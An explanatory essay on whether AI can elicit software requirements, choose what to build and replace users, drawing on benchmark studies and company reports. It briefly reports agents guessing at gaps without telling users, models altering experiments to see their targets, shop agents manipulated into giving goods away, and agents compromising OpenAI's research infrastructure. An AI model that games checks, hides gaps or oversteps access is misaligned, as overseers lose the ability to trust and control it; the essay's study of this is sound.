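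Others expect AI to help people write specifications that are closer to what they want. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications*, from the time of GPT-4, describes an assistant that proposes several candidate specifications, checks them for consistency and asks the designer questions in ordinary language until one specification is precise enough to verify. This was a plan rather than a working system, but current agents can already do much of it. *Intro to TLA+ for the LLM Era* assumes that leading models write TLA+ easily, but leaves engineers to understand their system and define what "correct" means.

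This reply is convincing about the formal language, because a designer who can judge examples no longer has to write formulas and may not have to read many. It is also plausible for requirements that most systems share, such as password resets, since these appear thousands of times in an AI's training data. But according to Imperial College London's essay, a complete formal specification of a large application is often harder and longer to write than the program itself. The designer of such an application may have to answer hundreds of questions, and will probably answer some carelessly.

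The assistant also has to know what to ask. It can easily ask about forgotten passwords, but it has little reason to ask about shared e-mail addresses unless someone at the clinic has mentioned patients who use them. Some older patients may share an address with a daughter who makes their appointments, and she would then receive the link to reset her father's password. Depending on the family, that could be a convenience or a breach of privacy.

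## Finding out what people need

A programmer who spent a morning at the clinic's front desk would probably hear that some patients share an e-mail address with a daughter. Developers call this work requirements gathering, or elicitation, and it involves more than asking people what they want.

### What the work involves

Finding out what people need starts with identifying whom the software will affect. At the clinic, these stakeholders include the receptionist who runs the waiting list, the nurses who judge urgency, the patients, and the relatives who make appointments for them. Someone then has to talk to them. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes four steps: preparing the interview, holding it, documenting the answers, and combining different people's views into one set of requirements.

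Interviews tend to miss what people do out of habit. The receptionist might say that urgent patients go first, but let a routine patient with a bus to catch go ahead of them. Watching the desk would reveal this exception, and someone would then have to ask whether the program should allow it.

People also want things that conflict. The doctors may want to see patients strictly in order of urgency, while the receptionist has promised some patients a fixed time. Somebody has to notice that no list can satisfy both and get the staff to agree on a compromise, such as keeping promised times unless an urgent patient would wait more than 20 minutes. An interviewer could not have discovered this rule even by asking good questions, because it did not exist until the staff agreed on it.

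People often learn what they want only by using something. *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*, an essay on a blog that appears to belong to the MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala, gives two reasons why asking them isn't enough. Users may find it hard to explain their purpose in enough detail, and they may not know what programmers could build or what it would cost. Few users are practiced at thinking through every situation a program might have to handle, so developers show them early versions. A nurse who sees a rough version of a waiting list may notice immediately that it doesn't show who needs an interpreter, even though she never mentioned this in an interview.

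### Language models as interviewers

Korn and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, conduct 33 written interviews. Students played a stakeholder who wanted software for either a hair salon or a business with three ski resorts. Each student first read a description of the role, which the team had used to list 8 or 12 requirements. With a three-sentence prompt, the model fully uncovered 60.9% of the requirements and partly uncovered another 12.8%. With a longer prompt based on published interview guidelines, it uncovered fewer, but reviewers noticed fewer mistakes in those interviews.

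The model made about as many mistakes as students who had received some training in interviewing. The comparison did not cover the share of requirements found, so we don't know whether those students would have found more. The model's main failure was missing about a quarter of the requirements. It also tended to end the interview quickly when a participant seemed short of time, sometimes without summarizing or asking who else to consult. The students who played the salon owner had an easier role than a real owner, because the description had already told them what they wanted. They also had no real interest in the software.

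Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReqElicitGym*, used a simulated client instead of people. They took descriptions of 101 websites and left out details about how visitors would use each site, what it would show and how it would look. On average, about six requirements were missing per site. The client, played by one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, gave the shortened description, and seven models interviewed it, one question at a time, for up to 20 turns:

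| Model | Average number of turns | Missing requirements uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% |

DeepSeek thus found about two of the six missing requirements, and Claude about half of one. Most models stopped early with most requirements still missing, but GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns and did little better, so longer interviews alone would not have solved the problem. No model found more than 1% of the requirements about appearance. Models allowed to reason before each question asked useful questions earlier but did not reliably find more requirements in total, and DeepSeek's score fell to 19%. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes the models' early questions as generic and proposes giving the models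 structured interview experience to draw on.

These scores don't show that the newer models were worse than GPT-4o. Korn and colleagues counted every requirement in the role description, including those a stakeholder would mention straight away, while Jin and colleagues counted only what the client had left out.

Analysing an interview may be easier for a model than conducting one. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), a model analysed transcripts of twelve interviews about cybersecurity work at real organisations. It scored 84.4% on finding stated requirements, on a measure that penalises both omissions and false finds. It also inferred unstated needs, 75% of which experts considered potentially useful. The test was more realistic than the role-play because the interviewees described real work, but the model did not have to decide what to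 ask them.

### Agents that guess instead of asking

Coding agents need some of the same skill when a user gives them an incomplete task. According to *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), benchmarks for coding agents mainly use complete instructions and no user, so a high score is little evidence that an agent would notice when something is missing.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this directly. They took 300 tasks, half of them in programming and half in writing database queries, and gave each three to five gaps by removing a detail, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. For example, one query asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop has to be. The agent can call a tool to ask a human, but a language model answers. It compares the question with a list of the gaps and returns the missing information, or replies that the question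 is irrelevant. The scores show how often an agent solved a task in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Queries, all information given | Queries, agent has to ask | Programming, all information given | Programming, agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
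| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

Typically, the agents assumed an answer and continued confidently. The drop is so large partly because the team kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever solve without asking, and because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent can therefore ask many good questions and still fail most of the tasks. Claude, for example, resolved 61% of the gaps in the query tasks. If it resolved each gap independently at that rate, it would fully resolve a task with four gaps in only about 14% of attempts (0.61⁴).

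The agents also could not have asked about everything at the start. When Claude had only the description of a query task and no access to the database, it found 11% of the gaps. Most of the others became visible only during the work, much as a programmer might discover halfway through coding that the clinic has two fields for a patient's arrival time.

In October, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, reported similar behaviour in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote 48 tasks in a complete version and six incomplete ones, with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four scaffolds, which makes 20,160 runs. An agent could ask questions, but nobody replied. The team recorded whether it asked, and checked whether it finished the task and obeyed the constraints of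 the complete version:

| Version of the task | Finished | Finished and obeyed the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0% |

The zero comes partly from the design, because a person who had never heard of a rule might break it too. But some rules covered access to protected profiles and credentials, and a careful person might ask before opening those. The agents rarely asked when the constraints were unclear. An agent at the clinic could produce a correct waiting list but, if nobody had told it not to, display every patient's diagnosis on the waiting room screen.

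In three of the scaffolds, agents asked a question in about 9% to 11% of the incomplete runs, and in the fourth, 27%. The scaffold affected this rate more than the model did, so the low rate is partly due to how people set agents up. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only three points when the constraints were missing.

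Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions that resolved gaps. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and practice on one kind of task improved its results on the other. This weakens the argument that developers can train AI on proofs but not on requirements. However, the reward depended on people listing the gaps in advance, which nobody can do for a clinic whose staff have not yet worked out what they want.

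### When the stakeholder is a model

Using a simulated stakeholder weakens some of these results more than others. Trinh and colleagues' model only matched questions to answers that people had written and checked. It may have rejected some sensible questions as irrelevant, but differences between its behavior and a person's could have had little effect on the results.

Jin and colleagues relied on their simulated client much more. To check it, they replayed 33 interviews with people and compared when the client and the person revealed each requirement. Agreement was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the replay also gave the client a label showing whether each question was relevant, which made agreement easier. The people interviewed may have been role-playing students, since the set has 15 interviews about a hair salon and 18 about ski resorts,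 the same as in Korn and colleagues' study.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a larger comparison, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information early and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks, so the agent never has to find out that it needs one.

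Tests with simulated users can overstate or understate how well agents would gather requirements from real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that such tests overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Replacing the model that played the user changed success rates by up to nine percentage points. Jin and colleagues also told their simulated client never to volunteer anything, whereas a real client often would.

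The exact percentages are therefore of little use to a real clinic. The finding that agents guess is more robust, because Huang and colleagues observed guessing without a simulated user. But all these tests used requirements that someone had fixed beforehand. No agent had to watch people at work, settle a disagreement between two stakeholders or learn from somebody's reaction to a prototype.

For now, the evidence favours Kleppmann's order of events over pron's view that an AI able to write large proofs could also work out requirements. By late 2026, agents were completing Lean proofs millions of lines long, but in most scaffolds agents asked about missing information in roughly one run in ten. However, nobody seems to have tested the same system on both kinds of work, and a better scaffold or more training could quickly close part of the gap.

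### Prompting as requirements engineering

Meyer argues that writing a prompt is harder than it looks because stating what software should do takes the same skill in abstraction and in dividing a problem into parts as programming does, even without the algorithms and data structures. Developers have managed with incomplete and slightly wrong requirements because programmers apply common sense. If AI generates the code, Meyer argues, it will do what people asked for, "rightly or wrongly", and requirements that used to be good enough may no longer be.

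The studies of coding agents suggest a slightly different danger, which is that agents fill gaps, often plausibly, but seldom tell the user. A human programmer may also guess wrong, but is more likely to mention the gap to a colleague or ask the client about it at the next meeting.

Meyer thinks this matters more for some software than for others. Users tolerate errors in what he calls casual software, such as a demonstration for investors or a program for planning a dance club, and people with little training already build such programs with AI. Businesses and operators of critical systems need more reliable software. He says coding typically accounts for only 10% to 20% of the cost of those projects, so faster coding leaves most of the cost unchanged.

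He proposes what he calls "vibe-contracting", in which AI suggests contracts, such as the "ensures" clauses in Dafny, along with the code. The developer specifies a little, implements a little and runs a proof tool, then corrects whichever part is wrong and repeats the process.

This can reveal some missing requirements. Suppose the clinic's developer tries to prove that every patient has a place on the list. The proof might fail for patients with no recorded arrival time, and the developer would then have to ask what the staff do with them. But the proof won't reveal a need that both the code and the contracts leave out, such as the interpreter. Meyer relies on people to catch such omissions. He says the need for human insight and common sense "will never go away", but gives no argument for this.

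### Replacing a system that already exists

In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, written when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was new, Eric Drexler sorts software by how much people would have to contribute to its specification. He thinks properties that are desirable almost everywhere, such as not crashing and keeping out intruders, would require almost no human effort. The human work needed to replace an existing system would be "potentially small and informal". For new functions, people would still have to explore the options and choose among them, with help from AI.

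The AI that rewrote the zlib compression library in Lean is a good example of replacement. The old library and its test suite already showed what the new program had to do, so the AI had little to ask anyone. Drexler doesn't want AI to copy every bug. He expects users to accept moderate changes, as they do with a new release, if the software becomes more reliable or efficient. But he acknowledges that anyone who keeps improving how a program behaves will eventually be specifying new functions.

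Suppose the clinic's old program lists equally urgent patients by surname, and every morning the receptionist reorders them by hand in order of arrival. An agent that observes only the program will reproduce the surname order, but one that also compares the lists with the times doctors saw each patient can notice the difference and ask about it. That question could replace much of an interview, so the task has become smaller.

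Less work remains in finding out what the clinic needs because people did much of it earlier. The old program reflects its first developers' conversations with the staff and years of complaints, and the receptionist's corrections show where it is still wrong. Neither contains much about people the program never served. If the clinic wants to add online booking, its records won't show what stopped some patients from making an appointment at all.

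### Programs that ask for programs

*Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* describes an AI economy in which most requests for new software come from other programs. People are hard to understand, partly because evolution put little pressure on human minds to be easy for others to read. A program must have a precise meaning, because a computer has to run it. It may also have a formal specification, and whoever writes a new program for it can copy the relevant parts.

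The essay's example is a function, power(x, n), that raises x to the power of n. A program that uses it notices that n is 13 in half the cases and creates a faster version for that number, power13, which needs only five multiplications. The specification of the new function follows from the old one:

`for every x: power13(x) = power(x, 13)`

Nobody has to interview a user, and a proof checker can confirm that the new function is correct. The essay's author expects most software projects to become more like this as AI agents do more of the economy's work and deal mainly with one another. Only a few agents at the edge of each group would deal with people. Web browser development is already partly like this, because developers can take many requirements from published internet standards.

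The author grants that writing a specification for the whole system of agents "remains at least as hard as usual". But the work per program shrinks. If a hospital's staff settle their goals once and agents derive a thousand programs from them, nobody has to interview the staff for each program. A mistake in the goals also affects more programs. If the hospital forgets to say how to treat equally urgent patients, all the programs that sort patients may have the same omission, even though each has a valid proof.

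Current AI agents are also less suitable as requesters than the power function. They run on neural networks, and the author acknowledges that it is hard to work out from such a system's structure what it "wants". If one agent uses ordinary language to ask another for a program, the second has to interpret the request much as it would a person's.

If a goal doesn't settle a requirement, no one can derive the requirement from it. The faster power function takes up extra storage, and a program can decide whether the speed is worth the storage if someone has specified how to weigh the two. A hospital's scheduling agent might find that it can shorten waits by moving the nurses' lunch breaks to three in the afternoon. Unless someone has told it how much the breaks matter, it has to ask or guess.

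## Choosing what to build and doing without users

A hospital's scheduling agent that asks how much the nurses' lunch breaks matter is still working on a task that somebody gave it. pron's objection extends to an AI that decides which programs are worth having and eventually replaces the people who use them.

Both claims combine a question of ability with a question of authority. Suppose the clinic can afford a waiting-list program or another nurse, but not both. The question of ability is whether an AI can tell which would help patients more, and the question of authority is whether the clinic should then do what the AI recommends. The manager may be worse than the AI at predicting the result and still make the decision, because she is accountable for the clinic's money and patients.

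Researchers can test how well AI chooses what to build by carrying out the ideas that AI and people chose and comparing the results. They have done this mainly with research ideas.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, gave 43 researchers one project idea each, on topics such as reducing bias in language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average carrying out their idea and writing a short paper about it. They could adjust the experiments but not the central method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the projects from 1 to 10. An earlier study had already collected scores for the same ideas before anyone had tried them:

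| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher as proposals, but scored the human ideas higher after the projects were carried out. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures, which is the study's firmest result. The final ranking is less certain. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when each idea is counted once, none of the final differences is significant.

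The experts were also poor at predicting which ideas would turn out well, since scores before and after the work were only weakly related in most cases. A clinic manager who reads ten AI proposals for new software should therefore put little trust in how convincing they sound. Asking another AI to judge them may not help. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models reviewing papers gave too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

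Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and it had no chance to learn from the results of its ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, gave newer models that chance. A model proposed a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, and a program turned each into code, ran the experiment and returned the result. For the next batch, the model varied and combined the ideas that had beaten the starting point, and also looked for ideas unlike any it had tried. After at most ten rounds, the best results were:

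| Task | Starting point | AI search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to solve mathematics problems (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Train a small language model to a fixed standard (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in the first row came from the best student in a Stanford course, and the one in the second row came from a public competition. The search narrowly beat that student but took more than nine times as long as the best competitors' method.

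The team also tried reinforcement learning, the kind of training that developers use with proof checkers. It raised the average quality of one model's ideas but did not improve the best ones, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to carry out. This matters for choosing products, where one excellent idea is worth more than a hundred acceptable ones. However, this was only one experiment with a fairly small model.

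People had chosen both tasks and the measure of success, and they had to protect that measure. During early development, models several times changed the program so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. An agent that tested scheduling programs at the clinic and kept whichever gave the shortest average wait could go wrong similarly, by removing the longest-waiting patients from the list.

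Anthropic got a more striking result within the same limits when it gave agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between a poor method and an ideal one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

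The AI did not choose the problem in any of these experiments. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents more of that choice. The agents received the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then compared these with human papers published in 2026, looking for matches in five parts of each idea, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. Human papers matched one another on about 11% to 14% of these parts, with rarer matches given more weight. The AI proposals reached 18% of that level.

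The agents' problems and motivations matched people's far more often than their concrete approaches did. This is a little surprising because AI companies usually describe their models as strong at carrying out work and weak at choosing goals. But an agent can identify popular problems by reading the literature, and popular problems aren't always the ones most worth solving.

A low score also doesn't prove that an idea is bad, because a good proposal that nobody else had thought of would count as a failure. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate a selection without telling them the source. The AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. But these ratings are predictions, and similar predictions proved unreliable once people carried out the ideas in the 2025 study. The six models also included small ones such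 as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

### Agents that run shops

Shops test this more directly, because customers either buy what the agent has chosen or they don't. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude in charge of a kiosk in its San Francisco office. Claude lost money at first and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The business became profitable with newer models and better tools, including software for keeping track of customers, but Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide. When The Wall Street Journal tried a similar kiosk, the agent ended up offering everything for free, and the team stopped the trial after three weeks, Wilkins recounts in Futurism.

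The start-up Andon Labs moved on from vending machines to shops and cafés. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market in San Francisco, run by an AI agent called Luna. The founders gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna sets the prices and chooses the stock, which has included board games, tote bags and books about AI. Judging by the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), it also ordered too many candles. People still do the physical work. Fortune (2026) describes how the agent in charge of a café advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers.

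It is hard to say whether Luna chooses well. Soon after the opening, the founders told KTVU that a profit within three months was unlikely. But *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quotes one of them as saying that the shop was already making a profit. Neither remark means much without accounts that include rent and wages, and none of these trials seems to have given a human shopkeeper the same budget for comparison.

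Still, the kiosk's recovery shows that early failures may not be permanent. Better models and changes to the scaffold took it from losing money to making money within months. And Luna does choose products, which no agent in the research experiments did in the same sense. But its founders decided that there should be a shop and that it would be judged by profit. A clinic has no single measure like profit to give an agent, because shorter waits, fewer mistakes and less tired nurses all matter, and somebody has to weigh them against one another.

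### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about themselves

Both companies have published figures on how much of their own research AI does. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that "people still set our research priorities", and that they also choose which findings to follow up and whether to expand, halt or release a system.

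By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This measures how long the agents ran and, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, does not show how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

High-level planning was a tiny share of the text the agents produced. This is weak evidence that people choose what to build, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code might take thousands of lines. Even if agents made half of the important decisions, planning might still be a small share of their output. OpenAI also calls its measurements preliminary.

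Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, as Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the term comes from a six-level scale by the research group Epoch AI. At the level Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Only at the next and highest level would AI also identify the problem, and Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude had reached that level. The rise to 26% is therefore a large increase in delegated work, but it doesn't measure how often Claude could choose the work well.

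Anthropic built the index from its own records, such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined a staff survey in the company's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. The September index uses work records, so that criticism does not apply to it directly, but nobody outside the company appears to have reproduced the 26% figure.

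Anthropic's best evidence on judgement itself comes from a test it described in June. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers took a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

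Anthropic picked only moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the result doesn't mean that the newer model has better judgement than they do. But every model faced the same moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% suggests that AI is getting better at small decisions within a project. Anthropic still reports "large performance gaps" in choosing goals and says it is unclear whether present training methods can close them. It also thinks that models may eventually acquire good research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

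### What it could mean to replace users

The second of pron's large claims, that AI will replace users, could mean several things:

| What AI replaces | At the clinic | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| The people who try out a program before its release | Models play patients who test online booking | Use the finished program |
| The person who operates a program | A patient's agent fills in the booking form | Want the appointment and turn up for it |
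| The program | An agent puts the waiting list in order each morning | Say what the order should be |

Developers already use simulated users, with mixed results. The simulated customers described earlier were more cooperative than real ones. Simulations do better when they have a lot of information about a particular person. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, the simulations predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

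But someone first had to interview each of those people for two hours, and survey answers are easier to predict than people's reactions to an unfamiliar program. Simulated patients might all get through the clinic's booking page while real ones give up and telephone, in which case the program would have failed however well it did in testing. A simulation can save users' time, but its results are useful only if they match what those users would have done.

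Amjad Masad runs Replit, whose agent builds apps from ordinary-language descriptions. In Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, he predicts that within three years people will use fewer apps and more agents, which will use the apps for them.

If he is right, some requirements will matter less, such as clear buttons on a booking page that a patient's agent fills in. Others will matter more. In the access rule discussed earlier, user(r) is whoever is logged in, so a request from the agent would count as a request from the patient. The clinic would have to decide what an agent may do in a patient's name, such as whether it may cancel an appointment without asking, and somebody would have to add this to the specification.

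Masad would also like to go further and remove the need for many apps. At present, a person with a problem makes or buys an app and then uses it to solve the problem. He would like the person to describe the problem and the agent to solve it directly, and he says he often uses Replit this way himself. But he expects the number of apps to grow rapidly before it declines. Replit's staff have built so many tools of their own that the company has dropped or reduced most of the analytics products it used to pay for.

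He has an obvious interest in agents, although he admits that the prediction might hurt a business that helps people make apps. He doesn't claim that agents can choose the problems. He compares his own AI to a brilliant intern who is "really sloppy and bad at ideas" and has to be directed.

Without a fixed program, there might be nothing for a proof to cover. A proof about the clinic's sorting routine holds every morning because the routine doesn't change, but an agent that orders the list by its own judgement could do it correctly on Monday and differently on Tuesday. The specification would still be useful, because a short, fixed program could use it to check each day's list for order of urgency, missing or duplicated patients and the treatment of ties, and reject a list that fails. In practice, many agents would probably write a small script for a repeated job like this, as Masad says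 Replit's does, and someone could then verify the script.

### Who decides what counts as success

Even in Masad's most radical version, somebody has a problem and is either satisfied with the result or not. This supports an argument that greater skill alone cannot replace users. A program succeeds if it gives the people it serves what they want, or at least what is good for them. An AI might learn to predict their wants better than any human designer, but their wants would still determine whether its predictions were right. If it predicts that the clinic's staff will want the oldest patients first, and after careful thought they don't, the AI has made a mistake. In chess, by contrast, the rules define winning, so a stronger player doesn't need anyone's preferences to win.

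The argument works better for aims than for the means of achieving them. Patients decide whether they want to walk without pain, but most accept that a surgeon knows better which operation would help. Much of what people call requirements is about means. The staff may ask for a longer waiting-room screen because they want fewer patients to come to the desk and ask how long they have to wait. An AI that understood this and proposed text messages would correct the request while respecting the aim. People can also be wrong about what they will like. So a user's authority doesn't require an AI to follow every instruction literally, and AI could take over a lot of the design work.

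pron could reply that people may hand over the rest as well. They are already handing over some of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. A model read the transcripts and classified who made each decision. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry the work out. Claude therefore made about 30% of the planning decisions.

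These figures show who made each decision, but that person would not necessarily have made it better. A user may keep a decision because Claude would get it wrong, or simply because it is the user's project. The sessions do suggest that the user's knowledge still matters. When the classifier rated users as novices at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users it rated as intermediate or better. Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than a background in programming, since people in software jobs succeeded only slightly more often than others. This suggests that the clinic's receptionist may be better placed than an outside programmer, though Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the results.

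People can also hand over a decision gradually. Masad describes an agent that maintains an app, collects requests from its users and shows the owner one proposed feature at a time, to accept or reject with a swipe. An owner who has accepted the last 200 proposals may start accepting new ones without reading them. The agent would then be deciding what the app becomes, although nobody chose to give it that power.

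People can let an agent make decisions without permanently giving up the power to make them. The Wall Street Journal's staff let an agent set prices and took that power back after three weeks, and the founders of Andon Labs can presumably do the same with Luna. As long as people can notice that they dislike the results and can stop the agent, they still have the final say, even if they make none of the daily choices. Keeping the final say becomes harder when a business depends on its agents and has no staff left who could do the work.

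The clinic's staff can take a decision away from an agent without being able to read a formula, so none of this requires formal-methods experts.

### Reserving the specification for people

A rule could keep people involved even where AI can do the work, and some AI safety proposals would suit such a rule. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification.

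This approach doesn't depend on AI being bad at writing specifications, and AI could help with all three parts. It has people approve the specification because a system whose safety is in doubt should not set the standard for its own safety. This matters more as AI becomes more capable, because people have more to lose if the standard is wrong. The large Lean proofs of 2026 are encouraging for the verifier, but they don't provide a world model or weaken Hatfield-Dodds's objection that someone must show that the model fits the world.

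OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, which similarly reserves a decision for humans, though without any proof. After discovering in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company used this authority to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. It paused because the agents had done something it did not want, and their skill at research was not a reason against pausing.

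A right to approve is of little use to people who can't tell what they are approving. Suppose a hospital's board must approve the safety specification for an AI system that adjusts drug doses. The AI has written a hundred pages of formulas and a two-page summary, and the board reads only the summary. If the summary omits the proof's assumption that every patient's recorded weight is correct, the board will approve that assumption without knowing about it. To make an informed decision, the board needs someone independent who can read the formulas, or at least test them with examples. A rule requiring human approval could therefore keep specification experts employed as auditors long after AI writes specifications better than they do.

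## Whether one ability brings the others with it

pron's argument depends on the premise that an AI able to do the hardest work can also do the easier work. If that is right, progress in proving should come with similar progress in gathering requirements and choosing what to build. Most of the tests described so far measured one kind of work at a time, often on different models. Tables that list many models' scores on many benchmarks give a more direct view of which abilities go together.

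### The common factor in benchmark scores

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks for 96 configurations. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as how long it reasons before answering. Eight of the benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long texts and following instructions. The other four imitated paid professional work or tasks that need several steps with tools. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically.

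Psychologists have studied such patterns in human test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor lay behind them. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, apply the same mathematics with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the questions. A simple version starts by putting all benchmarks on one scale. From each score, the researcher subtracts the benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives a value z. The next step is to find the weights w for which the weighted sum

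`g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K`

spreads the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Each of the K benchmarks has a variance of 1 after rescaling, so the component's share of the total variance is its own variance divided by K. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, that share would be

`(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K`

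With twelve unrelated benchmarks it would be 8%, and with r = 0.79 it would be 81%. Zhu's actual figure is 79.4%.

A principal component also picks up the errors and peculiarities of individual benchmarks. Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term and estimates what the benchmarks share, as Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Zhu extracted three factors, and the largest accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the total variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

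There is good evidence that a model's skills at different kinds of work are related, because its scores on most benchmarks predict the rest fairly well. When Zhu held back each of the four practical benchmarks in turn, the average score on the others accounted for 77% of the variation in the missing scores.

### What correlated scores leave open

A common factor describes differences between models. It doesn't show that any one model is equally good at everything, as these invented scores illustrate:

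| Model | Proves programs correct | Finds out requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 35% | 5% |
| Middle | 65% | 10% |
| Newest | 95% | 15% |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, and a single component explains 100% of the variance. Yet the newest model is the kind of AI Kleppmann expects, one that can write the proofs but still needs people to tell it what to prove. The method cannot detect this gap between the two abilities because it first rescales the columns, which removes the difference between their averages.

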